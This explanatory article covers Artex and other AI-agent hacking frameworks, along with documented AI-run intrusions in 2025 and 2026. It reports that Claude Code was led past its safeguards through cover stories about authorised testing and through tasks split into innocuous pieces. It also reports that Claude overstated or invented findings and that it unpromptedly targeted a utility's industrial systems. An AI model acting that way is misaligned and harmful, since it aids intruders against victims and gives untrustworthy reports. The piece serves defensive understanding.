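# Artex and other AI hacking tools in government intrusions

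## Security-testing software and the AI agents that run it

Artex is a program that directs AI agents in breaking into computer networks. Its developer published it in July 2026 for security testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's consent, but within weeks intruders were using it. *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on 1 December by Nextgov/FCW, which covers technology in the US government, reported that such software was turning up in real intrusions. In that article, Amazon executives say that attackers can move quickly and blend in even when the tools leave recognisable traces. The same day, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian federal networks, circulated an alert. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026)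 reported that the agency had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026).

### Permission

A penetration test is an attack that a system's owner has requested. Organisations hire experts to try to break in so that they can find and fix weaknesses (Ladkani, 2026, *ARTEX Didn’t Invent New Attacks. It Ended Our Grace Period*). Some large companies employ their own team of such experts, called a red team. Google says its red team's core mission is to prepare organisations for real-world attackers.

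Security testers look for the same weaknesses as criminals, often with the same software, because a test is of little use unless it resembles a real attack. Someone watching the network traffic may be unable to tell the two apart. The difference is that a tester has an agreement, normally in writing, on which systems they may attack, when, and how far. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, also depends largely on whether a person had authorisation, and much less on the method. Artex's developer stated that the tool was for authorised testing within defined scopes, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), but that statement does not bind people who download the code.

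Some attackers take advantage of the resemblance between attacks and authorised tests. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), an announcement of 5 December, warns defenders that hostile traffic may be labelled as authorised scanning. It also recommends that organisations run automated tests on their own networks, since the usual periodic test measures resistance only to attacks at human pace. The FBI is in effect advising people to use the kind of software it warns about, which is consistent if permission is what matters. Amazon was already testing its own systems this way in 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing *Wired*, described an internal system in which one group of AI agents looks for flaws in Amazon's infrastructure and another works out remedies. Amazon says the system can test more than 200 hacking methods in 90 minutes.

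### The stages of an intrusion

The FBI sorts the Artex activity it has seen into phases from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that defenders used long before these tools existed. An intruder first surveys the target from outside to learn which systems are exposed to the internet. The intruder then gets in through a flaw or with stolen credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that identify a person or program to a system. Once inside, the intruder sets up a way to return, takes control of more powerful accounts and moves to other machines. Stealing data is usually the last step. A penetration tester takes many of the same steps but gives the system's owner a report at the end.

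Each stage of an intrusion depends on the results of the previous one. For most of the history of hacking, a person had to read those results and decide what to try next, which took hours or days and gave defenders a chance to notice. The FBI reported that in some Artex intrusions, though not necessarily most, attackers went from initial targeting to privileged access (roughly, an administrator's powers) in under three hours. The bureau also found that Artex produces a lot of conspicuous traffic, which may well set off alarms, but it is concerned that the attacker may finish before anyone can organise a response.

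Nextgov/FCW reported in a November 2026 headline that hackers had breached an "unclassified intelligence system" of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. "Unclassified" describes the type of network and doesn't indicate how much harm the intruders did. The US government sorts secret information into three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to the damage its release could do to national security, and keeps it on networks separate from the public internet. An unclassified system is one that officials have not approved for information at any of those levels, but it can still hold sensitive records such as personnel files, medical records and law-enforcement material. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, disclosed that intruders had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people from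 unclassified systems.

### Cobalt Strike

Criminals were using security testers' software before AI agents existed. The best-known example is Cobalt Strike, which the security researcher Raphael Mudge released in 2012 as a commercial product for testers who wanted to imitate an intruder already inside a network. Pirated copies became standard tools for ransomware gangs, which lock victims' data and demand payment. On 31 March 2023 a US court allowed Microsoft, the product's owner Fortra and a health-sector security group to cut off servers running such copies. Microsoft said at the time that ransomware families associated with the copies had been involved in more than 68 attacks on health-care organisations in more than 19 countries. Spies also used Cobalt Strike, including in the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, which reached several US federal departments and which the US government attributed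 to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

Cobalt Strike is a useful but partial precedent. Its vendor screened customers and could sue over pirated copies, whereas anyone may copy open-source code. Cobalt Strike also gave intruders a convenient way to control machines, but a trained person still had to decide what to do with them.

By 2025 the same thing was happening to security-testing software that used AI. Ankura (2025), a consulting firm, reported that criminals had quickly adopted HexStrike AI, an open-source framework that brought together more than 150 security tools. A researcher had built it for defenders and testers.

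### What the tool adds to a language model

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It may be able to answer many questions about computer security, but it cannot connect to another machine, run a program or check whether an attempt worked. Someone using a model this way has to carry out its suggestions and type in the results. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) calls this basic prompting, and says the group reported in September 2026 that the more advanced attackers were starting to move on to "agentic workflows".

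An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, read the results and choose the next action. An AI hacking tool is a program that directs such agents through the stages of an intrusion, whether for a test or a crime. The terms are not yet standard. CISA calls these tools "agentic offensive frameworks", while others use "harness". CISA and the FBI also use "super intelligence" for what most people would call AI, which makes their documents sound more alarming than their contents are.

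In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers, who heads counter adversary operations at the security company CrowdStrike, compared the model to a car's engine and the harness to the rest of the car. According to the FBI, Artex comes without a model, and its user connects it to one from an outside provider. If a model company bans that user, the user can connect Artex to a different model.

*ARTEX and beyond* (2026), by security researchers at Cisco Talos, briefly describes how Artex divides the work. A person supplies a target and an objective. A planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with ordinary security tools. The program keeps a shared record of the machines and weaknesses found so far and of what remains to do. The record matters because an intrusion involves many small findings that are useful only in combination, and a model without it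 would lose track of them.

*FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (ThreatRoundup, 2026), a brief news summary, notes that people still pick the targets and supervise the runs. They need less skill than before, however. Meyers told ABC News that would-be hackers used to have the intent without the ability, and that now "you only need the intent to be successful". That is probably too strong, since plenty of attempts fail against well-maintained systems, but there is some evidence that skill matters less than it did. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that technical skill no longer separates low-risk from high-risk actors, but that orchestration, or how well they organise the AI's work, now does. The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught using its own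 models, so it may miss the most careful attackers and those who prefer other companies' models.

Most of the specialists agree that the tools do nothing new. CISA says they increase the speed and scale of attacks but don't change the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expresses the same view in the title of *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). In *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, Justin Elze of the security-testing firm TrustedSec attributes the success of these frameworks to the number and breadth of their attempts, including follow-up requests that the software adjusts as it goes. On this account, a tool can get in through repeated attempts without unusually clever methods.

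Greig reports that, according to Amazon, hackers used another tool, Cairn, to find what may have been a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker did not yet know about. If so, CISA's statement about vulnerabilities is a little too broad. Meyers's narrower claim, that the AIs have invented no new types of vulnerability or classes of exploit, would still hold if the flaw was of a familiar type.

### Identifying the tool and identifying the attacker

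Investigators recognise a tool by the traces it leaves, which may include characteristic names in its files and traffic or a characteristic timing of its actions. The FBI published such traces for Artex on 5 December, but cautioned that other AI tools produce similar bursts of rapid queries and that attackers can change or fake the labels on their traffic. It also cautioned that network addresses on rented cloud servers pass from one customer to the next, so an address that an intruder once used may now belong to a harmless business.

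In many cases the public evidence shows even less. Greig lists breaches that the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, among others, disclosed in the weeks before CISA's alert. The alert names no victims, and neither document establishes that AI tools were behind all of those breaches.

Correctly identifying the program establishes only which program ran. Attribution, the judgement about who ran it, needs other evidence: who rented the servers, what other tools the intruders used, which data they wanted and what they did with it. Analysts state how confident they are in an attribution, and they can be wrong. In a 2018 guide to attribution, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence ranked an attacker's habits as the most important indicator, because habits are harder to change than tools. AI hacking tools should make that indicator less useful,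 because if an agent chooses the steps, many of the habits an analyst sees come from the program and are shared by everyone who runs it.

Attributing Artex intrusions requires caution because different kinds of people use the tool. Cisco Talos found that its users were largely financially motivated criminals and China-linked groups. Talos judged that the tool's open release and later forks (copies of the code that other people change and distribute) had almost certainly helped it spread among them. The security vendor Barracuda blamed financially motivated criminals for an Artex intrusion into its own systems, according to TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026). CrowdStrike attributed attacks on South Korean financial firms to an "unknown threat actor". ThreatRoundup points out that researchers and red teams, rather than attackers, run some of the Artex control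 panels visible on the internet. The original version's Chinese-language interface is also weak evidence of who a given user is, since ABC News reports that Microsoft found other developers had published versions in different languages.

The degree of confidence in a finding also tends to get lost as others repeat it. Microsoft investigated the use of Artex against ConnectWise, a company that sells IT-management software. TechSpot reported that Microsoft called the attackers "likely Chinese". *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reported that Microsoft said Chinese state-backed actors had used the tool. Evidence that attackers are likely Chinese may not be enough to show state backing, because a group can work from China for its own profit without state support.

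## AI-run intrusions before Artex

Attackers were using AI agents to break into networks about a year before Artex appeared. The best-known early cases come from Anthropic, Amazon and the security company Trend Micro. These companies sell AI models, cloud computing or security products, so they have some interest in how dramatic the cases look. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), every operation Check Point documented came to light because the attackers were careless or because an AI provider was monitoring its own service, not because of the victims' defences. So the record probably leaves out more careful attackers and those who run models on their own computers.

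### Extortion with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, described a criminal who had used the company's product Claude Code to steal data and then demand money for not publishing it. Claude Code is an AI agent for programmers that can read and write files and execute commands on the user's computer. Anthropic labelled the operation GTG-2002 and said it had "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations within about a month, including government bodies, health-care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The stolen material included patient records, bank details, government credentials and export-controlled documents. Anthropic did not name the victims.

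The criminal gave Claude Code standing instructions, which set out preferred methods and a cover story about testing networks under official support contracts. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access gateways for weak ones, collected credentials inside victims' networks and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft software. After the thefts it went through victims' financial records to work out what each might pay, and wrote ransom notes to match. Unlike a typical ransomware gang, the criminal did not lock the victims' files. The notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, within two or three days. (Elsewhere in the same report Anthropic says that some demands exceeded $500,000.)

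The operation's success is harder to judge. When some early attempts to get malware past antivirus software failed, Claude Code supplied alternatives. Anthropic does not say how many victims paid or what first drew its attention to the accounts. It published simulated instructions and ransom notes instead of the originals, so outsiders can check few of the details. It banned the accounts, began building a detector for this kind of activity and shared technical traces with partners.

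### The espionage campaign

Anthropic detected a more ambitious operation in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It labelled the campaign GTG-1002 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, but the subheading of Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* stated that Claude Code had infiltrated 30 organisations, which was roughly the number targeted.

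A person had directed the work throughout the extortion case, which Anthropic now dated to June 2025. The espionage group instead built a framework around Claude Code that cut each intrusion into small tasks and passed them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms running defensive tests. The agents surveyed the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The underlying software was mostly ordinary open-source tools for penetration testing. Anthropic saw signs that the group later handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

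People chose the targets and had to approve the move from surveying to attacking, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In a shorter web version of the report, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example from the full report, the agents worked for one to four hours, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

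Anthropic estimated that the AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The figure is imprecise because Anthropic inferred it from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, and could see only what passed through Claude, so it may have missed work that the operators did elsewhere. The share also depends on how work is measured. The operator in the example contributed about 4% of the work by time, but surely a larger share by importance, since the attack could not go ahead without the operator's approval.

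According to Anthropic, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The web version of Anthropic's report at first gave Claude's request rate as thousands per second. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the corrected rate is faster than a person could manage by hand.

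Outside experts disagreed about how autonomous the operation had been. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90% figure and said the incident looked more like advanced automation under human direction. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but thought the overall account was probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial but thought they should not be dismissed, because the AI had largely orchestrated them. Anthropic and its critics agree that people supervised the main steps, and they differ mostly on how much credit to give the AI for the rest.

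A more serious complaint is that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same intruders have breached their systems. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised this omission, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, and another practitioner, Daniel Card, dismissed Anthropic's report as a marketing stunt. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Anthropic's competitor Meta, told a US senator who had raised the alarm that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", as The Stack reported. He meant that AI companies were using the case to obtain rules that would favour them.

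The lack of published evidence weakens the attribution more than it weakens the account of what Claude did. Anthropic has records of Claude's activity, but it did not explain how it linked that activity to the Chinese state. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, put that question to Anthropic through Fox Business. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy called the attribution "unfounded speculation", and no independent agency had confirmed it at the time.

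### The FortiGate campaign

In February 2026, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, published *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, which describes a much less skilled attacker. Between 11 January and 18 February that year, a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. FortiGates are Fortinet firewalls, which control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Amazon knew of no link to a state-backed group. It suspected that the attacker wanted money, largely because the targeting was indiscriminate.

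The attacker got in through firewall administrators' login pages that victims had left open to the internet with weak passwords and no second check, such as a code sent to a phone. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls. The attacker copied each device's settings, which can contain further passwords and a description of the network behind it, and used them to enter victims' internal networks. The attacker obtained the complete database of staff credentials at several organisations. The attacker also targeted backup servers, as criminals often do before a ransomware attack, but Amazon reported no ransomware. The total of 600 refers to devices, and some organisations owned several. Amazon did not say how many internal networks the attacker entered.

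The attacker in this campaign used AI mainly for planning and programming. They used at least two commercial services, which The Hacker News (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek. One wrote most of the tools and produced step-by-step plans, with estimates of how long each step would take and how likely it was to work. The attacker used the other when stuck inside a particular network, and once gave it the full layout of a live victim's systems, including working credentials, and asked for a plan to get further. Amazon recognised AI-written code partly by its style, such as comments that restated the obvious and more care over formatting than function.

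The attacker often failed. AWS found notes recording that victims had already patched the services under attack, that the necessary connections were closed, or that a known flaw did not apply to the victim's version. In the final assessment of one victim, the attacker described its key systems as "well-protected". When a plan failed, the attacker could not repair it or devise another, and moved on to an easier target. This is good evidence that ordinary precautions still worked in early 2026. Organisations that neglect them are still at risk, because an attacker who can scan the whole internet with little effort loses little by moving on.

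Amazon discovered the campaign when it found a publicly accessible server holding the attacker's tools, along with unencrypted attack plans, victims' data and source code. These files let Amazon study the operation from the attacker's side, including its failures. Amazon also published indicators that others could use, which makes its account easier to check than either of Anthropic's.

### Two campaigns in Latin America

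Trend Micro's 2026 report *Vibe Hacking* describes two campaigns. The first, SHADOW-AETHER-040, began in late 2025 and mainly targeted government bodies, but also hit financial, aviation and retail companies. Its Spanish-speaking operator or operators left a server exposed, where Trend Micro found their conversations with Claude. The conversations indicate that the campaign compromised six Mexican government entities between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026.

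Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, had found similar material and published first. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reported its findings on 25 February, and Trend Micro later matched the two sets of evidence. In a fuller report in April, Gambit raised the number of agencies to nine and said the campaign had continued until mid-February, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. Gambit listed 195 million taxpayer records and 15.5 million vehicle records among the losses. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* adds 220 million civil records in Mexico City, and servers in the state of Jalisco that held health records and data on domestic violence victims. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so these figures count records, not people.

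Several of the alleged victims disputed the findings. The national electoral institute told reporters that it had identified no breach, and Jalisco said that the attack had affected only federal networks, according to Claims Journal. SC Media's *Mexico reportedly breached via Claude exploitation* noted that the federal tax authority also dismissed the report. Gambit's account is detailed and draws on the attacker's own files, which makes a blanket denial hard to believe. The totals still call for some caution, because Gambit released its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, and because some of the recovered files are AI-written reports on what the attacker had found. Claude had sometimes made up findings in such reports during the espionage campaign.

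Claude Code helped to find weaknesses, wrote attack scripts and ran commands on the agencies' computers, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analysed data from 305 servers and produced 2,597 reports, which the attacker used to direct further Claude sessions. Gambit attributes about 75% of the remote activity to Claude. Check Point Research reports 1,088 human prompts and 5,317 commands, or about five commands per prompt. That is much closer supervision than Anthropic described in the espionage campaign. Trend Micro likewise concluded that the operators used the agent mainly as an assistant, interrupting and correcting it when it went off course.

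Claude also refused some of the work, often when the operators identified a target as a government body. It objected to a request to delete logs because genuine testers need to document what they do. The operators claimed to be carrying out authorised testing and got past the safeguards in about 40 minutes, Live Science reported, though Claude still refused occasional requests. Anthropic and OpenAI both banned the accounts. OpenAI also said that its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules, which is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports. Its models may have refused openly hostile requests but treated the analysis of server data as routine office work.

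In January 2026 the attacker broke into a Mexican water utility but failed to get from its office network into its industrial systems. According to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), the industrial-security company Dragos found that Claude had picked out a system connected with the utility's industrial equipment without being asked to look for one. Claude recommended guessing passwords and directed two rounds of attempts, all of which failed. SecurityWeek reported that Dragos found no evidence of access to any control system. Trend Micro also saw attackers fail elsewhere when the agent could not find a way from the first compromised machine to the rest of a well-configured network. According to Gambit, the agencies that lost data had often neglected to update software or change passwords.

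Trend Micro identified the second campaign, SHADOW-AETHER-064, in April 2026. It targeted financial organisations in Brazil, mainly to steal financial data. The AI agent scanned for exposed systems, collected credentials, created unauthorised accounts with administrator privileges and extracted data from databases. The evidence of AI use is less direct than in Mexico, because Trend Micro had no conversations to read and could not tell which model the attackers used. It relied on the attack scripts, some of which contained what looked like an agent's running account of its reasoning and decisions. It is therefore unclear how the work was divided between people and AI.

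The two campaigns used many of the same tools and methods, and Trend Micro at first considered whether they were connected. It decided they were separate mainly because the Brazilian material was in Portuguese. Language is limited evidence for this, since a model writes in whatever language its user requests, and Trend Micro acknowledges that the relationship is unknown. In both campaigns the agents wrote new scripts for many tasks, which security software that looks for known hacking tools is less likely to recognise.

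Check Point Research also considers the Mexican files relevant to the argument about Anthropic's espionage report. The files show a similar arrangement used for crime, and researchers recovered them from the attacker's servers without relying on the AI company. This makes Anthropic's general description of AI-run intrusions more believable, but it does not confirm the figure of 80 to 90% or the attribution to China.

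### From assembled systems to a ready-made one

Most of these attackers started with general-purpose AI services and had to add whatever else they needed themselves. The espionage group built a framework to divide and track the work. The operators in Mexico kept a folder of notes on each victim so that the agent could resume unfinished tasks, and the FortiGate attacker had AI write one script after another. This took time and some skill, and the attackers depended on accounts that the AI companies could close. Artex came with the planning, the agents and the shared record already built, so a user only had to connect a model and name a target.

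The FortiGate campaign makes this contrast slightly less clear. *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, by the security company Team Cymru, reported that one of the attacker's servers had been running CyberStrikeAI, an open-source testing platform that combines AI with more than 100 security tools. Its developer had published it in November 2025, and Team Cymru counted 21 internet addresses running it between 20 January and 26 February 2026. Team Cymru also saw traffic from the attacker's server to FortiGate devices, but this does not establish which program sent it. The Hacker News nevertheless reported that the attacker had used CyberStrikeAI to carry out the attacks. Amazon had described a mixture of AI-written scripts and well-known open-source tools, and had not mentioned CyberStrikeAI. At the least, someone with modest skills probably had a ready-made AI hacking tool about six months before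 Artex came out.

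## Artex: its origin, its design and its spread

An account called Autumn-27 published Artex on 26 July 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) attributes that date to Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems. The FBI also gives July, but Greig gives August, the month in which the FBI says malicious use began.

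Greig reported that The Wall Street Journal had identified the person behind the account as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. The identification rests on the newspaper's work, since the FBI's alert of 13 November gives only the account name. The same account publishes ScopeSentry, a program that lists an organisation's internet-facing systems and checks them for weaknesses. Censys calls ScopeSentry widely used, and more than 2,000 GitHub users have bookmarked it. Censys estimates that Artex collected between 1,500 and 2,000 bookmarks in its first ten weeks. That was a quick start for a specialist tool, although bookmarks show interest better than use. The developer's record also fits the claim that Artex was for testers, since someone who already maintained a scanner might well want to add agents to it.

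### How it works

Cox (2026) explains in *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'* that the user of Artex states a goal in ordinary words, and specialised agents carry out the steps with little further help. An outside language model supplies the reasoning.

Censys describes Artex as a layer of AI agents on top of ScopeSentry's reconnaissance, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. Artex can take in the lists of domains, network addresses and services that ScopeSentry has compiled, so the agents may start with a fairly complete inventory of the target. Part of the design also came from elsewhere. The documentation cites Cairn, another Chinese-developed tool, as a reference, YAC News notes. (Artex has no connection with the similarly named ARTEMIS, a research agent that Stanford University researchers released in December 2025.)

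The inventory helps to explain a pattern in the intrusions. The FBI says Artex is particularly good at finding and exploiting systems on the edge of an organisation, such as portals for suppliers, apps for employees and old services that nobody has switched off. These systems get less attention from security staff than the main website. A human intruder with limited time might skip them too, because most won't provide a way in, but an agent can check them all with little effort. The FBI also says that agents can map which organisations trust one another's systems, which would let an attacker enter a large company through a weaker supplier.

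Guillaume Valadon, who heads cybersecurity research at the company GitGuardian, exaggerated when he told ABC News that "even my grandmother can use" Artex, but some users clearly lack basic skills or care. Censys found 32 publicly readable file directories on servers running Artex. Some contained attack programs, and one exposed its operator's entire home directory, including the command history. A competent intruder would not normally leave such files public. Researchers find careless operators most easily, though, so the directories are weak evidence about the average user.

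### The models it runs on

Artex works with models from many companies. The FBI lists Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok, along with the Chinese models DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. In the attacker-controlled copies that analysts have examined, Chinese models are the most common, and DeepSeek's Flash family is the most used. The FBI says this is because the Flash models offer a good balance of capabilities, are relatively cheap, and have no observable guardrails when a user presents the work as penetration testing.

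Price matters more for running agents than for typing questions into a chat window. An agent calls the model again after nearly every step, and Artex can run several agents against several targets, so small differences in price add up. Some attackers avoid paying at all. Greig reports that Amazon found one operation in which attackers used stolen keys to access AI services, and used those services to search for more keys.

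How much the lack of guardrails matters is harder to judge. The operators in Mexico eventually got past Claude's safeguards, so a determined attacker can get work out of a more restrictive model. But refusals slow an attacker down, and they are a particular problem in a program meant to run unattended. An attacker has little reason to use a restrictive model if a less restrictive one gives similar results.

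Another, simpler explanation may be availability. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in mainland China, where Artex's developer reportedly comes from and where many of its first users probably were. The FBI's finding doesn't separate the effect of availability from that of price or guardrails. It also covers only the copies that analysts examined, and more careful attackers may choose different models. Attackers can also combine models. According to TechRadar, the attacker whom CrowdStrike tracked in South Korea mainly used a DeepSeek Flash model with Artex but was also running Claude Code and Grok.

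### The withdrawal

CrowdStrike published its findings on the South Korean attacks on 7 October 2026. The next day, Autumn-27 posted a statement on GitHub acknowledging that malicious actors had recently misused Artex. The developer denied any connection with the attacks and said that such use ran "entirely counter to my original intent", in the translation Cox quotes. Autumn-27 described Artex as a tool for learning, research and authorised testing, and announced that the project would get no more updates and would become closed source, meaning that the public could no longer read or copy its code.

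The code disappeared from the account at around the same time. It is unclear whether the developer deleted it or hid it, because GitHub shows the same "not found" page in both cases. YAC News points out that the statement is also ambiguous, because "closed source" suggests the developer may have kept the code for private use, while "no longer updated" suggests work on it has stopped.

By then Artex had been public for about ten and a half weeks, so attackers had had plenty of time to copy the code before the developer withdrew it. At least one had started early. Censys found that the South Korean attacker's directories were already open to the internet in mid-August, about three weeks after the release and seven weeks before CrowdStrike's report.

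Autumn-27 could not fully withdraw Artex because the developer had released it under the AGPL-3.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and share a program. People who distribute a changed version must offer its source code on the same terms. The licence is irrevocable for those who follow it, so the developer could close only later versions. It also doesn't let an author restrict what people use the program for, so the developer could not have made authorised testing a condition of use.

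### Forks, a paid edition and a tampered copy

The FBI reported in November that attackers could still get Artex through forks, archived copies, versions in other languages and a commercial edition. YAC News reported that ReversingLabs, a company that checks software for tampering, examined 184 compiled samples and sorted them into 11 families of forks with the same core. Some had new names, such as AntiFox, and some showed a harmless-looking page title to anyone who came across the console. At least one fork is described as continuously maintained, and another is an English translation. So development has continued without the original developer, and people who don't read Chinese can now use the program more easily than in July.

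The FBI and Google both mention a commercial edition, Artex Pro, but neither names the seller. The developer's move to closed source is consistent with a paid product, but it is weak evidence that the developer sells Artex Pro, because the licence also lets others charge for their versions.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warned on 6 November that another copy of Artex contained a backdoor, a hidden entrance that gave outsiders control of the computer running it. This copy was a ready-to-run package on a public software registry and had about 9,000 downloads. YAC News reported that 62 internet-facing installations were running the tampered version between 2 and 4 November. Download counts usually include repeat and automated downloads, while the figure of 62 leaves out installations that outsiders can't see. The Alliance drew on an independent researcher's disclosure and found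 no public report that anyone had used the backdoor.

If somebody did use the backdoor, it would also affect people who never installed the package. A penetration tester's computer may hold a client's passwords and a list of the client's security weaknesses, and an intruder's computer may hold data from many victims. The backdoor would also make attacks harder to attribute, since an attack launched from a tampered installation could come from the installation's owner or from whoever had the key to the backdoor.

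### Counting the consoles

Most estimates of Artex's spread are counts of exposed consoles, the web pages from which users set goals and watch the agents work. Companies such as Censys regularly contact public internet addresses, record the responses and look for ones characteristic of a particular program. These scans usually find an Artex console that faces the internet, whoever runs it.

The most frequently cited figure is the FBI's "over 1,600" exposed consoles as of early November, which Greig traces to Censys. Censys's own post, *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026), reports a lower number, 1,465 hosts, or individual servers. Neither Censys nor the FBI explains the difference. Censys updated the post four days after publishing it, so the FBI may have used another version or a later scan.

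Even the lower number is too high as a count of the separate installations Censys saw. Roughly 650 of the hosts belonged to two groups of identically configured servers, according to TechRadar. If each group is one large deployment, Censys saw about 815 distinct installations. That count is roughly half the FBI's figure and is better for estimating how many people or teams were running exposed copies.

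The count also misses many Artex consoles, because a console doesn't need to face the internet and a careful user would put it behind a firewall or on a private network, where a scan can't reach it. For this reason, Censys thinks the true total is probably higher, and the FBI says it is likely "significantly higher". Forks with new names and disguised page titles may also escape a search for the original. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many the count misses.

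Silas Cutler, a researcher at Censys, said that many Artex installations belong to authorised testers, according to a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Сотні хакерських ШІ інструментів Artex стали публічно доступними в інтернеті*. An exposed console is therefore not proof of a crime. Сизов adds that it is unclear why hundreds of the installations were open to the internet. TechRadar began its article by describing around 1,500 instances as "malicious", and only later said that not all of them were.

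Censys looked for signs of bad intent and found that 155 of the 1,465 hosts (about 11%) were also running at least one tool common in real attacks, such as Cobalt Strike. At least 70 were running CyberStrikeAI. This is suggestive, but testers also use Cobalt Strike, and a professional might well want to compare two AI tools on one server. Stronger evidence would have to show what a console was attacking and whether the target had agreed.

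Сизов reports that the consoles of more than 800 distinct installations were also reachable without a password, so a stranger could potentially have used someone else's copy to start an attack. Investigators who trace an attack to one of these servers would still have to show that its owner was responsible.

Later counts are higher but harder to interpret. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reported in December that researchers had identified 8,427 exposed consoles, counted by internet address. All but 831 first appeared after Artex was removed from GitHub. A few days earlier, Abdullahi's *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (2026) had reported a total of about 4,200 for AI hacking tools of all kinds. That number came from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet and warns network owners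 of problems. The foundation had begun daily scans for 15 such tools, according to its *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026).

Artex alone is unlikely to have twice as many exposed copies as the whole class of tools, so the two counts probably measure different things. The larger number may include every address at which a console has ever appeared, while Shadowserver counts those visible on a given day. Rented servers often change address, so a cumulative count could include the same console several times. Copies that researchers set up to study, or as decoys, would add to either number.

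For these reasons, the rise from 1,465 to 8,427 within about a month is not good evidence of a nearly sixfold increase in users, still less in attackers. But it makes it very unlikely that removing the code stopped people from installing Artex. Publicity may even have increased installations, because the attacks became widely known at almost the same time as the removal, and many people, criminals and others, must have first heard of the tool that week.

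### The argument over publishing such tools

Autumn-27's defence is that people who misuse a tool are responsible for what they do with it. The people who have since taken over distributing Artex also argue that if attackers already have the program, one more copy makes no difference. Cox, writing for the technology news site 404 Media, spoke to several who were offering it for anyone to download. The article's headline, "The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere", is a quotation that sums up their argument.

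That argument is largely true of an exact copy. It is less convincing for a version that someone has translated, repaired or packaged to run straight away, because each improvement brings in people who could not or would not have used the original. The tampered package shows that many users want convenience. The argument also gets stronger as more people act on it, since each new distributor makes the next one's claim more accurate.

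Testers have better reasons for wanting such code to be open. They can check what a program does before running it on a client's network, which matters a great deal when the program chooses its own actions. They can restrict it to what their contract allows, and can connect it to a model on their own computers so that the client's data never goes to an outside company. A small organisation that cannot afford a professional red team can at least try a free tool, and the FBI recommends automated testing. Defenders can run the program in a laboratory and learn to recognise its traffic. However, reading the published source would not have protected anyone who downloaded the tampered package, because it came already built.

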